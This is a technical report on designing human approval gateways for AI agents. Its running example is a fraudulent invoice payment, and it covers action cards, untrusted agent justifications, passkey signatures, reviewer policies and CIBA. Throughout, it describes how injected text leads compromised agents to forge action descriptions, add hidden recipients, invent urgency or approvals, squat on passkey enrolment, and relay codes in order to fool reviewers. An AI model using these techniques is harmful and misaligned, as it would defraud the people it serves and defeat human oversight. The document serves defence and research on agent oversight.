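The simulated reviewers faced two sets of attacks. One was a scripted suite of 28 scenario variants, run 27,108 times, in which a fully compromised agent used one technique per scenario. The other came from AgentDojo, a public benchmark of office, travel, banking and Slack tasks with matching prompt injections. For this set, the team replayed the benchmark's own list of correct tool calls without a live agent and inserted the attacker's calls before the last consequential one, which gave 609 task-attack pairs. In both sets, an attack counted as successful only if it appeared in a mock record of payments, messages and other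 effects, whatever the agent reported.

In the main display test, the agent described the action the user wanted but requested the attacker's action. Against the exact reviewer, this attack succeeded 54% of the time with an agent-written card (95% confidence interval 42–65%) and 3% of the time with Agent Step-Up's card (0–11%). One-time codes did no better than the agent-written card. The attack's success rate fell from 67% to zero in the banking tasks but stayed at 19% in the Slack tasks, because the gateway's rules allowed some web requests without approval. Those requests account for all of the 3% that remained overall.

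The 3% shows only that the gateway's card contained the evidence a perfect reviewer would need, which the agent-written card did not. Kodathala and colleagues call the exact reviewer circular and better than any person, because it already knows what the correct card looks like, so it was bound to refuse any wrong action that the card displayed. With the perceptual reviewer, forged descriptions in the scripted suite succeeded every time on an agent-written card and 10% of the time on the gateway's card, though that 10% depends on the assumed error rates. The benefit disappears if the reviewer can see the agent's justification on the card and believes it. Language models acting as reviewers caught far more attacks with the gateway's card.

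The mode that showed only payee and amount tests an older idea, the European payment rule that a payer must see those two details. It worked well in the banking tasks, where forged descriptions got past the exact reviewer only 1% of the time. Other tools have more places to hide something, such as an email's subject, body or extra recipients. Across all the tasks, when the agent described its actions honestly, the perceptual reviewer let through 20% of attacks with the short display and 6% with the full card.

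The fuller card didn't stop legitimate work in these simulations. All 97 harmless AgentDojo tasks finished, with an average of 0.75 approval requests per task.

### The Verifiable Action Card in a working browser

Irshad and colleagues tested a similar card with live models operating a browser. Their Verifiable Action Card system reads the action from the form and rechecks the outgoing request. It also marks text from web pages as untrusted before the model reads it, assesses the risk by comparing the descriptor with the user's instruction, and displays the result on a card.

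The card appears in the browser's own frame, outside the web page, so the page can't restyle it or push part of it out of view. Refusal is the default. The card warns of elevated risk if the recipient is an outside party the user didn't name, if the user didn't state the amount, or if the agent tries to submit something when the user asked only for information. A recipient counts as named only if the full address or its domain appears in the user's instruction, so an attacker's address that merely borrows a name from the request still triggers the warning.

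The benchmark has 24 scenarios, 13 of them attacks and 11 of them legitimate tasks. The main results come from 293 trials on five models:

| Approval step | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 80% |
| Ordinary confirmation using the button's label | 72% | 77% |
| Verifiable Action Card | 0% | 78% |
| Verifiable Action Card without marking of page text | 0% | 77% |

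With no approval step, the success rate ranged from 68% to 100% depending on the model. Two models accounted for 248 of the trials, and the other three for between 7 and 20 each. In a separate small run on GPT-4.1, the rate fell from 80% to 0%.

With the card in place, agents still reached the harmful step in 76% of attack trials, so the models had not become more cautious. The approval step stopped them at that point. The ordinary confirmation did little because its text came from the page, and a reviewer who reads "Save draft" has no reason to refuse.

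These reviewers were also simulated, and their rule for the card was to refuse anything it marked as elevated risk. The 0% therefore measures whether the software flagged every attack, not whether a person would heed the warning.

The software also blocked none of the legitimate tasks, but Irshad and colleagues designed those tasks to pass a correct check. Each was either an ordinary submission with no outside recipient or one whose recipient and amount the user had supplied. The invoice is harder because an instruction to pay this month's Northfield bill contains neither the account nor the amount. The published rules would flag the genuine payment to 1207 as well as the fraudulent one to 9931, and the simulated reviewer would refuse both. An accounts team would need to check payments against something better than the instruction, such as the company's existing supplier list.

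### What people do with accurate information

Studies of real people suggest that accuracy alone helps much less than the simulations imply. In *What I Sign Is Not What I See*, Qin and Duan (2026) showed 30 people, most of them experienced, simulated requests from a cryptocurrency wallet. Participants agreed to sign a request from a suspicious contract as often as a routine spending request (43.3% of the time) and rated the two almost equally risky (2.90 and 2.93 out of 5). The screens contained technical details that many participants couldn't interpret.

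Qin and Duan then built a decoder that translates such requests into plain language and points out risks. In a test with 128 people, those who used it identified risky requests more accurately than those who saw the ordinary wallet screen, and reported less mental effort. An approval card probably needs the same kind of translation, because "the company has never paid this account" is easier to act on than a full account number.

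*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing approval cards directly. In the study, 80 volunteers each used one of four displays to judge six harmful and six harmless requests from an agent.

| Display | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
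| Exact arguments added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| User's instruction and full event log added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

People who saw the exact arguments, which are roughly what a gateway's card shows, still approved 43.3% of the harmful requests. Much of that approval rate can't be blamed on the display, because two-thirds of the harmful requests looked acceptable on their own. In one scenario, a user allows the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden text leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, and several steps later the agent asks to send the file to the auditor. The tool and recipient are permitted and the file name is unremarkable, so an accurate card for that one email would show nothing wrong.

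People also missed harm that was visible in the request itself. They approved 10 of 40 such requests with the full log and 7 of 40 with the organised display.

The organised display quotes the user's restriction and shows the exact action. Above the buttons, it shows how earlier steps led to the current one, for example that the attachment contains data from raw invoice rows. The software works this out by recording which files the agent read before writing each new file, without consulting the agent's account. In a separate test, the software detected 89.2% of 120 violations.

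Hossain and colleagues can't yet say that organising the facts helps. After adjustment, the rate of harmful approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower with the organised display than with the log, but the 95% interval ran from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. Each display had only 20 participants, all unpaid volunteers recruited through social media. For violations that depended on a chain of several earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with each display.

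## Treating the agent's written justification as untrusted input

The card for the payment to account 9931 has a collapsed box near the bottom that contains the agent's justification. Suppose the agent has written there, "The supplier changed banks and finance has agreed," a claim it took from text hidden in the invoice. A reviewer who opens the box sees an explanation for both odd details on the card, the unfamiliar account number and the note about a first payment. The sentence also implies that a colleague has already dealt with them.

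### Text about an action and text inside it

A card may also contain free text that is part of the action, such as a payment reference that the supplier will see on a bank statement, or the subject and body of an email. The descriptor includes this text, and the reviewer must be able to read all of it, because an email to the right person can still reveal information it shouldn't.

A developer can tell the two apart by asking whether removing the text would change the action. A payment's reference is part of the action because the bank receives it, but the agent's justification for the payment is not. Some tools accept an argument called "reason", which could be either. If the tool saves that text in the company's ledger, the text is part of the action. If the tool ignores it, the developer should remove the argument from the schema and have the agent send the text separately as a justification.

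Text inside an action can mislead a reviewer too. In one test case from Kodathala and colleagues, a payment transfers 880.00 while its memo gives a net amount of 80.00. The gateway can't delete the memo, because the bank will receive it. The card therefore quotes the memo among the agent's arguments and takes the amount from the amount field.

Removing the justification doesn't stop a compromised agent from making claims to the reviewer, because it could write "agreed with finance" in the payment reference instead. But the reviewer would then see the claim as part of a message to the supplier, where it would look out of place.

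### How a justification misleads the reviewer

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, includes "human-agent trust exploitation" among its top ten risks for AI agents. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) describes the problem as "confident, polished explanations" that led people to approve harmful actions. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* adds emotional manipulation and "fake explainability". Sotiropoulos and colleagues give an example incident for six of the ten categories but not for this one, so their post is better evidence that security specialists take the risk seriously than of how often it happens.

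False urgency is the simplest technique. The hidden text might state that Northfield will stop deliveries at noon. If the agent repeats this, the reviewer has a reason to skip the checks that would expose the fraud.

A claim that an action was already approved makes checking seem unnecessary, but the claim may be false even if the agent believes it. Kodathala and colleagues summarise a case from *Agents of Chaos* in which an agent asked for confirmation before a destructive reset and then double-checked. Both confirmations came from the person who had requested the reset, who was not the owner. If the agent had written "the owner confirmed this twice" in its justification, it would have passed its own mistake on to the reviewer.

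Other techniques depend on how the gateway displays the text. An agent can format a sentence to look like the gateway's own output, such as a supplier check marked "passed". It can also link to a page it describes as finance's written agreement. If the attacker wrote that page, a reviewer who opens it to check the claim will find only the attacker's confirmation.

The justification can also do damage after the reviewer has refused the payment. Companies copy approval requests into tickets and logs that other agents read. An agent that updates supplier records next month might find "finance has agreed" in an old ticket and treat it as fact. OWASP has separate categories for poisoned memory and for false signals that spread through automated systems, and a stored justification can contribute to both.

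### A simulated reviewer who believes the agent

Kodathala and colleagues measured the worst case with their simulated trusting reviewer. The table shows how often forged descriptions succeeded against this reviewer in the AgentDojo tasks.

| Tasks | Agent-written card | Agent Step-Up card | Agent Step-Up card without the justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 46% | 46% | 2% |
| Travel | 30% | 30% | 5% |
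| Banking | 67% | 67% | 1% |
| Slack | 80% | 80% | 20% |
| All | 54% | 54% | 5% |

The accurate card didn't help this reviewer until the team removed the agent's justification. Even the display that showed only a payee and an amount did better than the full card, because it contained no text from the agent. With that display, 18% of attacks succeeded.

The two cards have identical figures because of the reviewer's rule. Agent Step-Up collapses the justification by default, but the simulation assumes that the reviewer reads and believes it. The result therefore shows how much damage such a reviewer could do, but not how many real reviewers behave this way.

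The team's formal proofs also depend on the reviewer deciding from the trusted part of the card. The researchers used Tamarin, a program that searches every possible run of a protocol for attacks, to prove that an action runs only if the reviewer approved it. If the reviewer can rely on the agent's description instead, Tamarin finds an attack in which the agent describes a payment of 5 to Alice, the card is for a payment of 500 to an attacker, and the reviewer approves it. The signature is still valid because the reviewer's device signed the real payment, so an auditor who checked it later would find nothing wrong.

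### Fifteen language models as reviewers

Some products use a language model as the reviewer, so Kodathala and colleagues also tested 15 models from nine vendors. They wrote 23 attacks and 11 harmless requests that looked somewhat suspicious. For each one, a model read the user's original request and one of three displays: the agent's description alone, the gateway's card with the justification in a box marked untrusted, or the card without the justification. The models made 6,120 decisions.

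The 15 models refused 30% of the attacks when they saw only the agent's description and 98% when they saw the card with the justification. Every model improved, with individual refusal rates ranging from 13% to 52% on the description and from 90% to 100% on the card. In one attack, the user asked the agent to email a report to a manager, and the agent added a blind copy to another address without mentioning it. All 15 models approved the email when they saw only the description and refused it when they saw the card. One model approved the description because "the action matches the user's request exactly", then refused the card because the user hadn't asked for the extra recipient.

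Much of this improvement comes from information that the description left out. The models caught none of the hidden recipients, forged descriptions or padded commands from the description alone, and all of them from the card. But the description was enough for them to catch 96% of the web addresses with look-alike characters, because the agent had repeated the suspicious address in it. With the card, their lowest detection rate was 88%, for attacks that openly swapped in a plausible value, such as an account number with two digits transposed.

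Models also refused 16% of the harmless requests when judging from the card, but none when judging from the description. Most of these refusals came from a flaw in the test material, which used placeholders such as "<report placeholder>" instead of real message bodies. Of the 103 refusals, 88 cited the placeholder as the reason, and without those the rate would be about 2%. This flaw can't explain the high catch rate, which would still be 92% if every attack refusal that cited a placeholder counted as a miss. The placeholders also show why the text inside an action has to appear in full, since a reviewer who sees only a placeholder can't tell whether the right report is going out.

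Removing the justification from the card changed at most two of each model's 34 decisions in the paired comparison. Unlike the simulated trusting reviewer, these models used the trusted part of the card when they had it.

That is encouraging, but the test was easier than the invoice case. Each model had the user's exact request, and many of the attacks plainly contradicted it. The instruction to pay Northfield names no account, so a changed account doesn't contradict it. Only three of the 23 attacks came from the group that used pressure, such as urgency, claims of authority or text addressed to the machine reviewer. Many of the others came with a false or incomplete description, which an accurate card exposes. "The supplier changed banks" is harder to deal with because it makes clear that the account is different and gives an innocent explanation.

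Za and colleagues found in a 2025 poster that agents' justifications made monitoring models more likely to approve actions that broke the rules. Kodathala and colleagues, who cite the poster, suggest that a card built from the action largely removes this effect. Their results support this for lies about what the action is, but provide much less evidence about plausible excuses for an action that the card shows accurately.

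### How persuasive explanations affect people

*When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) reports a study in which 205 people each saw 40 questions with an AI's answer and explanation. The answer was wrong in 30 of them. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 and chose what they had based it on. In about 65% of cases they chose the explanation, and in those cases they trusted wrong answers almost as much as right ones (4.53 against 4.59, not a statistically significant difference).

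Participants who relied on their own knowledge did better, with average trust of 4.47 in wrong answers and 5.76 in right ones. A reviewer who knows Northfield's account number has a similar advantage, and the gateway can show the account on file to reviewers who don't.

The most persuasive explanations in the study tended to have a neutral tone and cite sources or statistics. Flattery and emotional appeals generally did worse. A filter that looks for urgent or manipulative language would therefore catch clumsy justifications but pass a calm one that includes an invoice number and the name of someone in finance. The study measured trust in answers to test questions, though, and people may be more careful when approving a payment.

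Labels and warnings seem to help only modestly. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, with agents the researchers had secretly compromised. They then asked participants whether anything had seemed unusual, and counted an answer of "unsure" as noticing.

| Warning | Share who noticed something |
|---|---|
| A notice at the start | 8.6% |
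| A label beside every response | 20.0% |
| An alert that interrupted the task | 25.0% |

The label beside every response most closely resembles an "untrusted" mark on a justification, and four in five people who saw it still noticed nothing. Some participants took the warnings as evidence that the system was safe, and one said an alert had "improved my overall sense of safety".

Interruptions helped most when the agent's work was easy to check. With the alert, the share of participants who noticed a problem rose from 6.3% to 40% in a task about cover letters, but only from 7.9% to 15% in one about travel bookings. The exact differences between the warnings may be unreliable, because the paper lists group sizes of about 100 each in one place and 183, 60 and 60 in another. The participants were also working with an agent's output and did not have an accurate card for each action.

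### What the gateway can do with the text

The simplest treatment is to omit the justification from the card. This removes the false urgency, the imitation labels and the links, and it is the only treatment that protected the simulated trusting reviewer. However, it also prevents an honest agent from explaining an unusual request.

By default, Agent Step-Up collapses the agent's justification under a label, and Weng also shows the agent's account only as labelled, untrusted text. A label identifies the author but doesn't help the reviewer tell whether the claim is true. Collapsing the text may be more effective, since some reviewers will never open it, but the experiments by Kodathala and colleagues did not measure how many reviewers would open it.

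If the gateway shows the justification at all, it should show it as a short block of plain text, with no headings, images or clickable links and with a visible code for each invisible character. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the Lies-in-the-Loop attacks exploited flaws in how approval dialogs display Markdown, a simple formatting language, and that some injected text changed the appearance of the dialog. These measures stop tricks that depend on layout, but the sentence about the supplier's bank contains no formatting and would pass unchanged.

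Another option is to replace free text with fixed reason codes, such as "invoice due", "refund" and "supplier details changed", which leave no room for a link or an invented conversation with finance. The agent still chooses the code, so the code is still an unverified claim. A gateway can safely use it to add a check, such as a search for an approved change of bank details, but should never use it to skip one. Kodathala and colleagues found a similar problem with the claimed origin of an action. In one of their scenarios, an agent falsely claimed that a user had requested a change to the agent's memory, and that claim alone was enough to avoid an approval request.

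The most useful treatment for payments is to check the facts in a system of record (the database that the company treats as authoritative), as the LEANGUARD system does. For the invoice, the gateway could add this to the card:

```text
Supplier record (checked by the gateway)
  Account on file for "Northfield Paper":   "...1207"
  Account in this payment:                  "...9931"  DIFFERENT
  Approved change of bank details:          none found
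```

It is safer for the gateway to run the same checks on every payment, whatever the agent wrote. If a language model picked out the claims to check from the justification, the attacker's text would influence which checks take place. The agent also mustn't be able to edit the records used in these checks. If the accounts agent can update the supplier file, it can add account 9931 before requesting approval, and the fraudulent payment will pass. A claim that "finance has agreed" should count only if someone in finance recorded the agreement through a channel that the agent can't use.

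A missing record doesn't prove that a claim is false, because Northfield might have changed banks yesterday. Hossain and colleagues' monitoring software therefore has a separate "unknown" result. In one test, the researchers withheld part of the event record and had the software block every action with an unknown result. Agents then completed only 76.7% of the harmless tasks. The researchers suggest sending such cases to the reviewer with a clear statement of what evidence is missing.

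When a supplier's bank details change, the reviewer should next check with the supplier. TechRadar's *How AI fraud Is evolving faster than AP & procurement defenses* advises companies to treat any such change as a possible breach until they have verified it through a second channel. The phone number has to come from the existing supplier file, since a fraudulent invoice may include the attacker's number. *How to spot a fake AI generated invoice*, from the accountants' professional body ICAEW, reports similar advice that finance teams should keep checking until they are satisfied, whoever has contacted them. If Northfield confirms the change, someone in finance can update the supplier file. The agent can then resubmit the payment, and the card will show a match.

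### Keeping the text for an audit

The justification is worth keeping because investigators will want to know, after a fraud, what the agent wrote and whether the reviewer saw it. But it should not be part of the descriptor. If it were, the reviewer's signature would seem to endorse the claim that finance had agreed. A compromised agent could also reword one sentence of the justification so that a gateway that merges identical requests would treat the same payment as a new one.

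The gateway can instead save the text in a separate log entry with the approval request's identifier, and record whether the card displayed the text. The blog post *AI Agent Approval Prompts Are Not Authorization* similarly leaves the agent's rationale out of its minimum list of 14 fields for the main record. The list includes the tool's arguments, the rule that triggered the request and pointers to evidence.

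Storing only a digest of the justification is less useful, because an investigator can use it to confirm that a surviving copy is genuine but the digest doesn't contain the text itself. Someone could also guess a short, predictable sentence by hashing likely candidates, unless the gateway added a secret random value before hashing. A digest makes most sense when the text contains personal data that the company plans to delete.

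A stored justification is still untrusted, and it becomes more dangerous if other agents can read it. A ticket can contain the approval identifier and the reviewer's decision, and the justification can stay in a log that only investigators open.

### Judging an action without the agent's reasons

The descriptor records what an action is but not why anyone needs it, so without the agent's justification a reviewer can know exactly where EUR 4,800 is going and still not know whether the company should pay it. This is a fair objection to leaving the justification out, but the agent is rarely the only source of reasons. For an invoice, the reviewer can look at the purchase order, the delivery record and the user's request to the agent.

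Hossain and colleagues' study supports using those other sources. People who also saw the user's instruction and the event log approved fewer harmful requests than those who saw only the exact arguments, and answered more comprehension questions correctly (76.7% versus 67.9%). The user's instruction also helped the software monitor. When the researchers removed the comparison with the user's rules, detection of violations that built up over several steps fell from 86.2% to 37.5%, and false alerts rose from 4.2% to 12.5%.

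*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) also gives a small example, in which a model reviewed 18 actions without seeing the assistant's side of the conversation. The model referred ten of them to the user, including all seven that went beyond the user's task.

The objection is stronger when the reason exists only in the agent's own reasoning. A coding agent might ask to delete a folder because it has concluded that the folder contains only old build files. No company record will confirm this, but the reviewer can learn from the justification what to look for, and the gateway can list the folder's contents. An honest agent's explanation may also reveal a misunderstanding, such as when it describes one folder and the card shows another.

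For coding work that is easy to undo, showing the justification as plain text in a collapsed box therefore seems a reasonable compromise. For payments and permanent deletions, the gateway should leave the justification off the card and let the reviewer ask for it after reading the trusted information. If the justification would change the reviewer's decision from refusal to approval, the reviewer should first confirm it with someone other than the agent. For this invoice, that means calling Northfield.

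## Proving who gave the approval

The gateway has sent out the card for the payment to account 9931, and the answer "approve" comes back. A compromised agent may have produced that answer, so before any money moves, the gateway has to verify that it came from a person and that the company lets that person approve payments like this one.

### Answers that prove too little

Both the agent and anyone else with access to its chat channel can write a "yes" there, and the agent may have little more than the name beside a message to tell these people apart. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that rejected a copied display name in one channel but accepted it in a new private channel and gave the impostor administrative control.

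In the first channel, the agent had noticed that the account's permanent user ID didn't match the owner's. Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's ID in the agent's instructions, although they expect this to be much harder across several platforms that don't share a stable identifier. An ID also identifies an account, not the person using it, so checking it doesn't help once an attacker has taken over the owner's account.

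An agent that relays a reviewer's one-time code can attach it to a different request. The agent can also compute the code itself if it can read the secret shared by the reviewer's authenticator app and the gateway, since both derive the code from that secret. Kodathala and colleagues modelled a typed "yes" and a relayed code in Tamarin, a protocol checker. For each, Tamarin found an attack that ran an action the reviewer had not approved.

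### How a passkey approval works

A passkey replaces the shared secret with two linked keys, one private and one public. It follows Web Authentication, a standard that browsers and phones already use for logging in without a password. Agent Step-Up uses it like this:

1. The reviewer registers a phone. The phone creates the two keys, keeps the private key and sends the public key to the gateway, which stores it under the reviewer's name.
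2. When a payment needs approval, the gateway sends the phone a challenge, a value computed from the payment's digest and other details of the request.
3. The phone verifies its user with a fingerprint, a face scan or a PIN.
4. The phone signs the challenge with the private key, together with the address of the website that presented it.
5. The gateway checks the signature with the public key. It also checks that the address is its own and that the phone recorded a successful user verification.

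An agent that has seen every earlier signature still can't make a new one. Checking a signature is also fast. In Kodathala and colleagues' laptop tests, the gateway verified a passkey approval in a median of 3.4 milliseconds.

The public key is also useful to an auditor, who can check signatures with it but can't create them. Kodathala's earlier gateway, aiAuthZ, protected its records with a shared key, so anyone who could check a record could also have forged it. Kodathala and colleagues found no signed approval record in any of the ten agent runtimes they audited, which store an approval as an unsigned flag or something similar.

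A vendor can advertise signed approvals even if reviewers have no keys of their own. *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026), a draft specification from the company EMILIA Protocol, therefore grades approvals by who holds the private key. It recommends device-bound keys and requires user verification for every signature made with one. It allows keys held in software where a passkey is impractical, but the record must show the lower assurance. In some older systems, the operator of the approval service logs the reviewer in and then signs on the reviewer's behalf. The draft advises treating such a signature as the operator's claim that the reviewer agreed.

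The private key must also be out of the agent's reach. A passkey stored on the computer that runs the agent gives no independence under Kodathala and colleagues' definition. Some passkeys synchronise between a person's devices, so a company should check that a copy doesn't end up on that computer.

### Closing enrolment to the agent

A signature proves which key signed, and the gateway's records link that key to a name. Suppose a new finance manager hasn't registered a phone yet. If the gateway accepts the first passkey that arrives under the manager's name, the agent can register one of its own and approve the payment to 9931. Every later check will succeed, because the signature matches the key on file.

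Kodathala and colleagues call this enrolment squatting. Their proofs assume that only the holder of the reviewer's device can register the first passkey. When they removed that assumption, Tamarin found attacks on four of the properties it had proved, including the guarantee that the reviewer's own device had signed.

Agent Step-Up uses a one-time enrolment token to prevent an agent from registering a passkey in the manager's place. An administrator creates a registration link that contains the token and gives it to the manager through a channel the agent can't use. When the manager opens the link on their phone, the phone registers its passkey and the token stops working. The agent can't register first because it doesn't have the token, and it can't use the link if it finds it after the manager has registered.

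Emailing the registration link to the manager is risky because an accounts agent may well read the manager's inbox for invoices. The administrator can avoid this by handing over the link in person or letting the manager scan it from the administrator's screen. Replacing a lost phone requires the same care, since an attacker who can persuade the help desk to register a "replacement" doesn't need to defeat the original passkey.

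The people who run the key directory can abuse it too. Schrock points out that an operator who can't forge a manager's signature can still enrol a false key under the manager's name, "relocating the forgery rather than preventing it". The draft therefore requires the company to sign the directory with its own key. If the company leaves the directory to the operator, each new entry needs a second signature from either a company administrator or a group of reviewers who have already enrolled.

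None of this proves who held the phone. Schrock leaves that to whoever checks identities at enrolment, and even the best of those checks can fail if a manager tells an assistant the phone's PIN.

### Choosing the reviewer

A genuine signature from the wrong person shouldn't release the payment. The gateway has to take the list of eligible reviewers from the company's policy, because the request comes from the agent. For payments to new accounts, the policy might contain something like this:

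```yaml
action: pay
condition: account not in supplier file
eligible_reviewers: [finance-manager-a, finance-manager-b, finance-director]
approvals_needed: 2
excluded: [requesting-agent, employee-who-set-the-task]
accepted_answer: passkey with user verification
```

If the hidden text in the invoice names a different approver and the agent copies that name into its request, the required approvers stay the same. Schrock requires the verifier to refuse an approval if the people named in it don't match the set that the current policy selects, even when every signature is valid. If the verifier can't reach a directory or policy that it needs, it returns "indeterminate", which never counts as a pass.

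Everyday business software already works this way. Stripe's *Set up two-party approvals* describes account rules for sensitive actions. Designated reviewers approve or refuse each request in Stripe's dashboard or mobile app.

The number of approvals should also come from fixed rules. AWS warns against letting a language model set an action's risk level if the model has read the same untrusted content, since that content could lead it to choose a low level. In this example, text in the invoice could reduce two approvals to one.

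Reviewers need suitable authority. TYPO3's *ADR-133*, a design decision from an open-source website management project, lets people approve only changes they could make themselves. Otherwise, a junior employee could use the agent to do things their own account doesn't allow. Finance teams would need to adapt this rule because they often separate the right to approve a payment from the right to start one. *ADR-133* also rejects approvals from deleted or disabled accounts.

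Schrock forbids whoever initiated an action from approving it and, when a policy calls for several approvals, requires them to come from different people.

The initiator is usually the agent, so the rule still allows the employee who gave the agent its task to approve the request. This is appropriate for a personal assistant, since the user knows best what they asked for. But the rule would not have stopped the destructive reset that Shapira and colleagues report, which someone other than the owner requested and confirmed. A policy that accepted only the owner's signature would have stopped it. A company also has to consider dishonest employees, so the example policy excludes the person who set the task as well as the initiator.

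### When a model gives the answer

Language models did well as reviewers when they saw the gateway's card, so a company might reasonably let one approve routine actions. The danger is that a model's answer is recorded as a person's.

Microsoft's open-source Agent Governance Toolkit, which Microsoft (2026) describes as adding "runtime governance" to agents, has a rule against this. Its approval protocol can include a model's advice, but that advice can't satisfy a stage that requires a human. Kodathala and colleagues ran the toolkit's code and confirmed that it enforces the rule. A workflow can therefore have a model flag the unfamiliar account number and still wait for the finance manager.

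Other designs don't always require a person to approve. *SUDP* (Yu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol in which an agent proposes an operation, an "authorizer" approves it, and a separate custodian, which holds the password or key, carries it out. The authorizer is typically a person with a personal device, but can be another agent with its own authority. TYPO3 lets an automated account clear a pause before read-only steps, but not release a change.

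Microsoft's rule is the right one for the invoice because the manager is accountable for the payment, and a model that reads the card also reads text the attacker may have influenced. The gateway can enforce the rule by accepting only a person's passkey signature, with user verification, at the human stage.

### Approval through an identity provider

Many companies already have an identity provider, a service that logs their staff in to other software. A gateway can ask that service to obtain the approval. The usual standard for this is Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA). *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow* (Fernandez, Walter and colleagues, 2021) defines it for cases where the person approving isn't using the device that makes the request. Its examples include a bank teller who needs to authenticate a customer and a shopper who uses their phone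 to authorise a payment at a card terminal.

The software making the request, called the client, sends the provider a hint that identifies the user, such as an email address, and can add a short message for the user. The provider immediately returns a reference number and then contacts the user's phone. If the user logs in there and consents, the provider issues tokens, which the client either collects or receives automatically. These include an ID token, which is the provider's statement about who logged in, and an access token, which the client can use to carry out the request. If the user refuses or doesn't respond in time, the client gets an error.

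This is much better evidence than a "yes" in the chat, because the agent can't log in as the manager on the manager's phone. It supports the claim that the provider authenticated a certain user and that the user consented to a request, but it doesn't show that the user signed the payment's details. According to Kodathala and colleagues, CIBA produces a bearer token, which works for whoever holds it, but no signature from the user. Yu and colleagues likewise rate a device's signature over one specific operation as stronger direct evidence than a provider's statement about the user.

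The provider also decides how to authenticate the user. The client can request a particular strength of login, but the provider may use another and report it in the ID token. A gateway that requires a fingerprint or a PIN has to check the token for the strength used before it accepts the answer.

Fernandez and colleagues intend CIBA's optional message to appear on both devices so that the user can match them, and they recommend including something like a random code. The message is easy to misread as a description of the action. If the agent controls one of the screens, it can show the right code beside a false description of the payment. An extension called Rich Authorization Requests can carry structured details such as the payee and amount, but those details still come from the software that made the request. Some products already combine the extension with CIBA for agents.

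The security of the approval therefore depends largely on which program acts as the client. If the agent is the client, it picks the person to ask, writes the message and receives the token. If the gateway is the client, it takes the hint from the company's policy and the details from the descriptor, and the token never reaches the agent. The standard also allows a secret user code, which stops strangers from sending prompts to someone's phone. But a manager who typed that code into the agent's chat would let the agent send more prompts.

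CIBA may become the usual way for agents to get human approval. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft by engineers from companies including OpenAI, Okta and Amazon Web Services, recommends applying existing login and permission standards to agents. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, has adopted the draft and replaced it with its own version. According to API Evangelist's summary of the draft, a local "approve this tool call?" prompt is not an authorisation decision. The agent has to turn the user's click into a real authorisation event before it accesses the protected resource, and CIBA is for cases where the authorisation server requires human approval.

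### A phone or a prompt on the agent's machine

Picking up a phone for each approval would take a manager longer than answering a prompt on the computer that runs the agent. Kodathala and colleagues compared the two methods, using the same accurate card for both.

The results matched in 137 of 140 scenario cells and in every AgentDojo comparison. The other three cells differed because Agent Step-Up let the reviewer also approve similar future actions, which the on-machine version did not. The phone itself therefore made no measurable difference, which the team reports as a negative result.

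But this result was almost inevitable, because the simulated attacker controlled the agent but never the machine's display, which made the on-machine prompt trustworthy by design. The tests of the Verifiable Action Card, which also appears on the agent's machine, made a similar assumption. These results support using an on-machine prompt when the agent is confined, for instance to a web page or a sealed container. They provide no evidence about an agent that has broken out, or one that could run any program on the computer from the start.

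On a compromised computer, malicious code could cover the approval prompt with a false one or press the button itself. A separate phone keeps both the card and the decision out of that code's reach. The phone's signature also lets an outsider check later which key approved the payment. Kodathala and colleagues base these two arguments for the phone on their threat model and proofs. They consider the phone worthwhile when the agent's machine may be compromised or when someone will need proof of the approval later. The simulations can't show whether people read a card more carefully on a phone.

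The second device doesn't have to be a phone. If the accounts agent runs on a server, the manager's laptop is already a separate machine, and a passkey there can be just as independent. But when a coding agent runs commands on its developer's laptop, any approval prompt there is on the same machine as the code it is supposed to control. Even a phone loses its independence if the agent can operate it, for example through software that mirrors the phone's screen on the computer.

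## Binding an approval to its target, identities and time window

A genuine signature from the finance manager can still release the wrong payment. If it covers only a session, or a message such as "payment approved", an attacker can attach it to the payment to account 9931. The signature has to cover the details of one payment, and European law already requires something similar of banks.

### Dynamic linking in European payment rules

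The dynamic linking rule in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) ties the authentication code for a remote payment to one amount and payee. The bank may accept each code only once, and it must be impossible to forge a code or work out a new one from earlier ones. A code for a payment of EUR 4,800 to account 1207 therefore can't be used to pay account 9931 or to pay account 1207 twice.

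The regulation doesn't prescribe a method, but its introductory text (Official Journal of the European Union, 2018) mentions one-time passwords and digital signatures among the possible solutions. The European Banking Authority (EBA), which answers questions about how to apply the rules, was asked about hardware tokens that accept only digits, although European account numbers also contain letters. It replied in *Definition of payee for dynamic linking* that a code may cover part of the account number, or none of it, provided that a change of payee still invalidates the code.

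In another answer, the EBA says the code doesn't have to be computed on the payer's device. A bank could therefore comply by storing the payment on its own server and recording which code belongs to it. The payer would then depend on the bank's record, since the code itself would contain no information about the payee.

The regulation also allows one code for a batch of payments if the code is specific to the total amount and the payees. Read literally, this rule would let an attacker move money from one payee in the batch to another, because neither the total nor the list of payees would change. An approval should cover every detail of an agent's action, so Agent Step-Up starts from the digest of the whole descriptor.

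### From the digest to a signed challenge

The reviewer's phone could sign the digest alone. But the signature would then not show which approval request it answered, or whether the reviewer had also agreed to similar payments in future. Agent Step-Up therefore puts the digest into a second, smaller record and hashes that too:

```text
h = SHA-256(canonical JSON(descriptor))

c = SHA-256(canonical JSON({
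      tag:          a fixed label for approvals
      digest:       h
      approval_id:  id
      nonce:        n
      grant_digest: g
    }))
```

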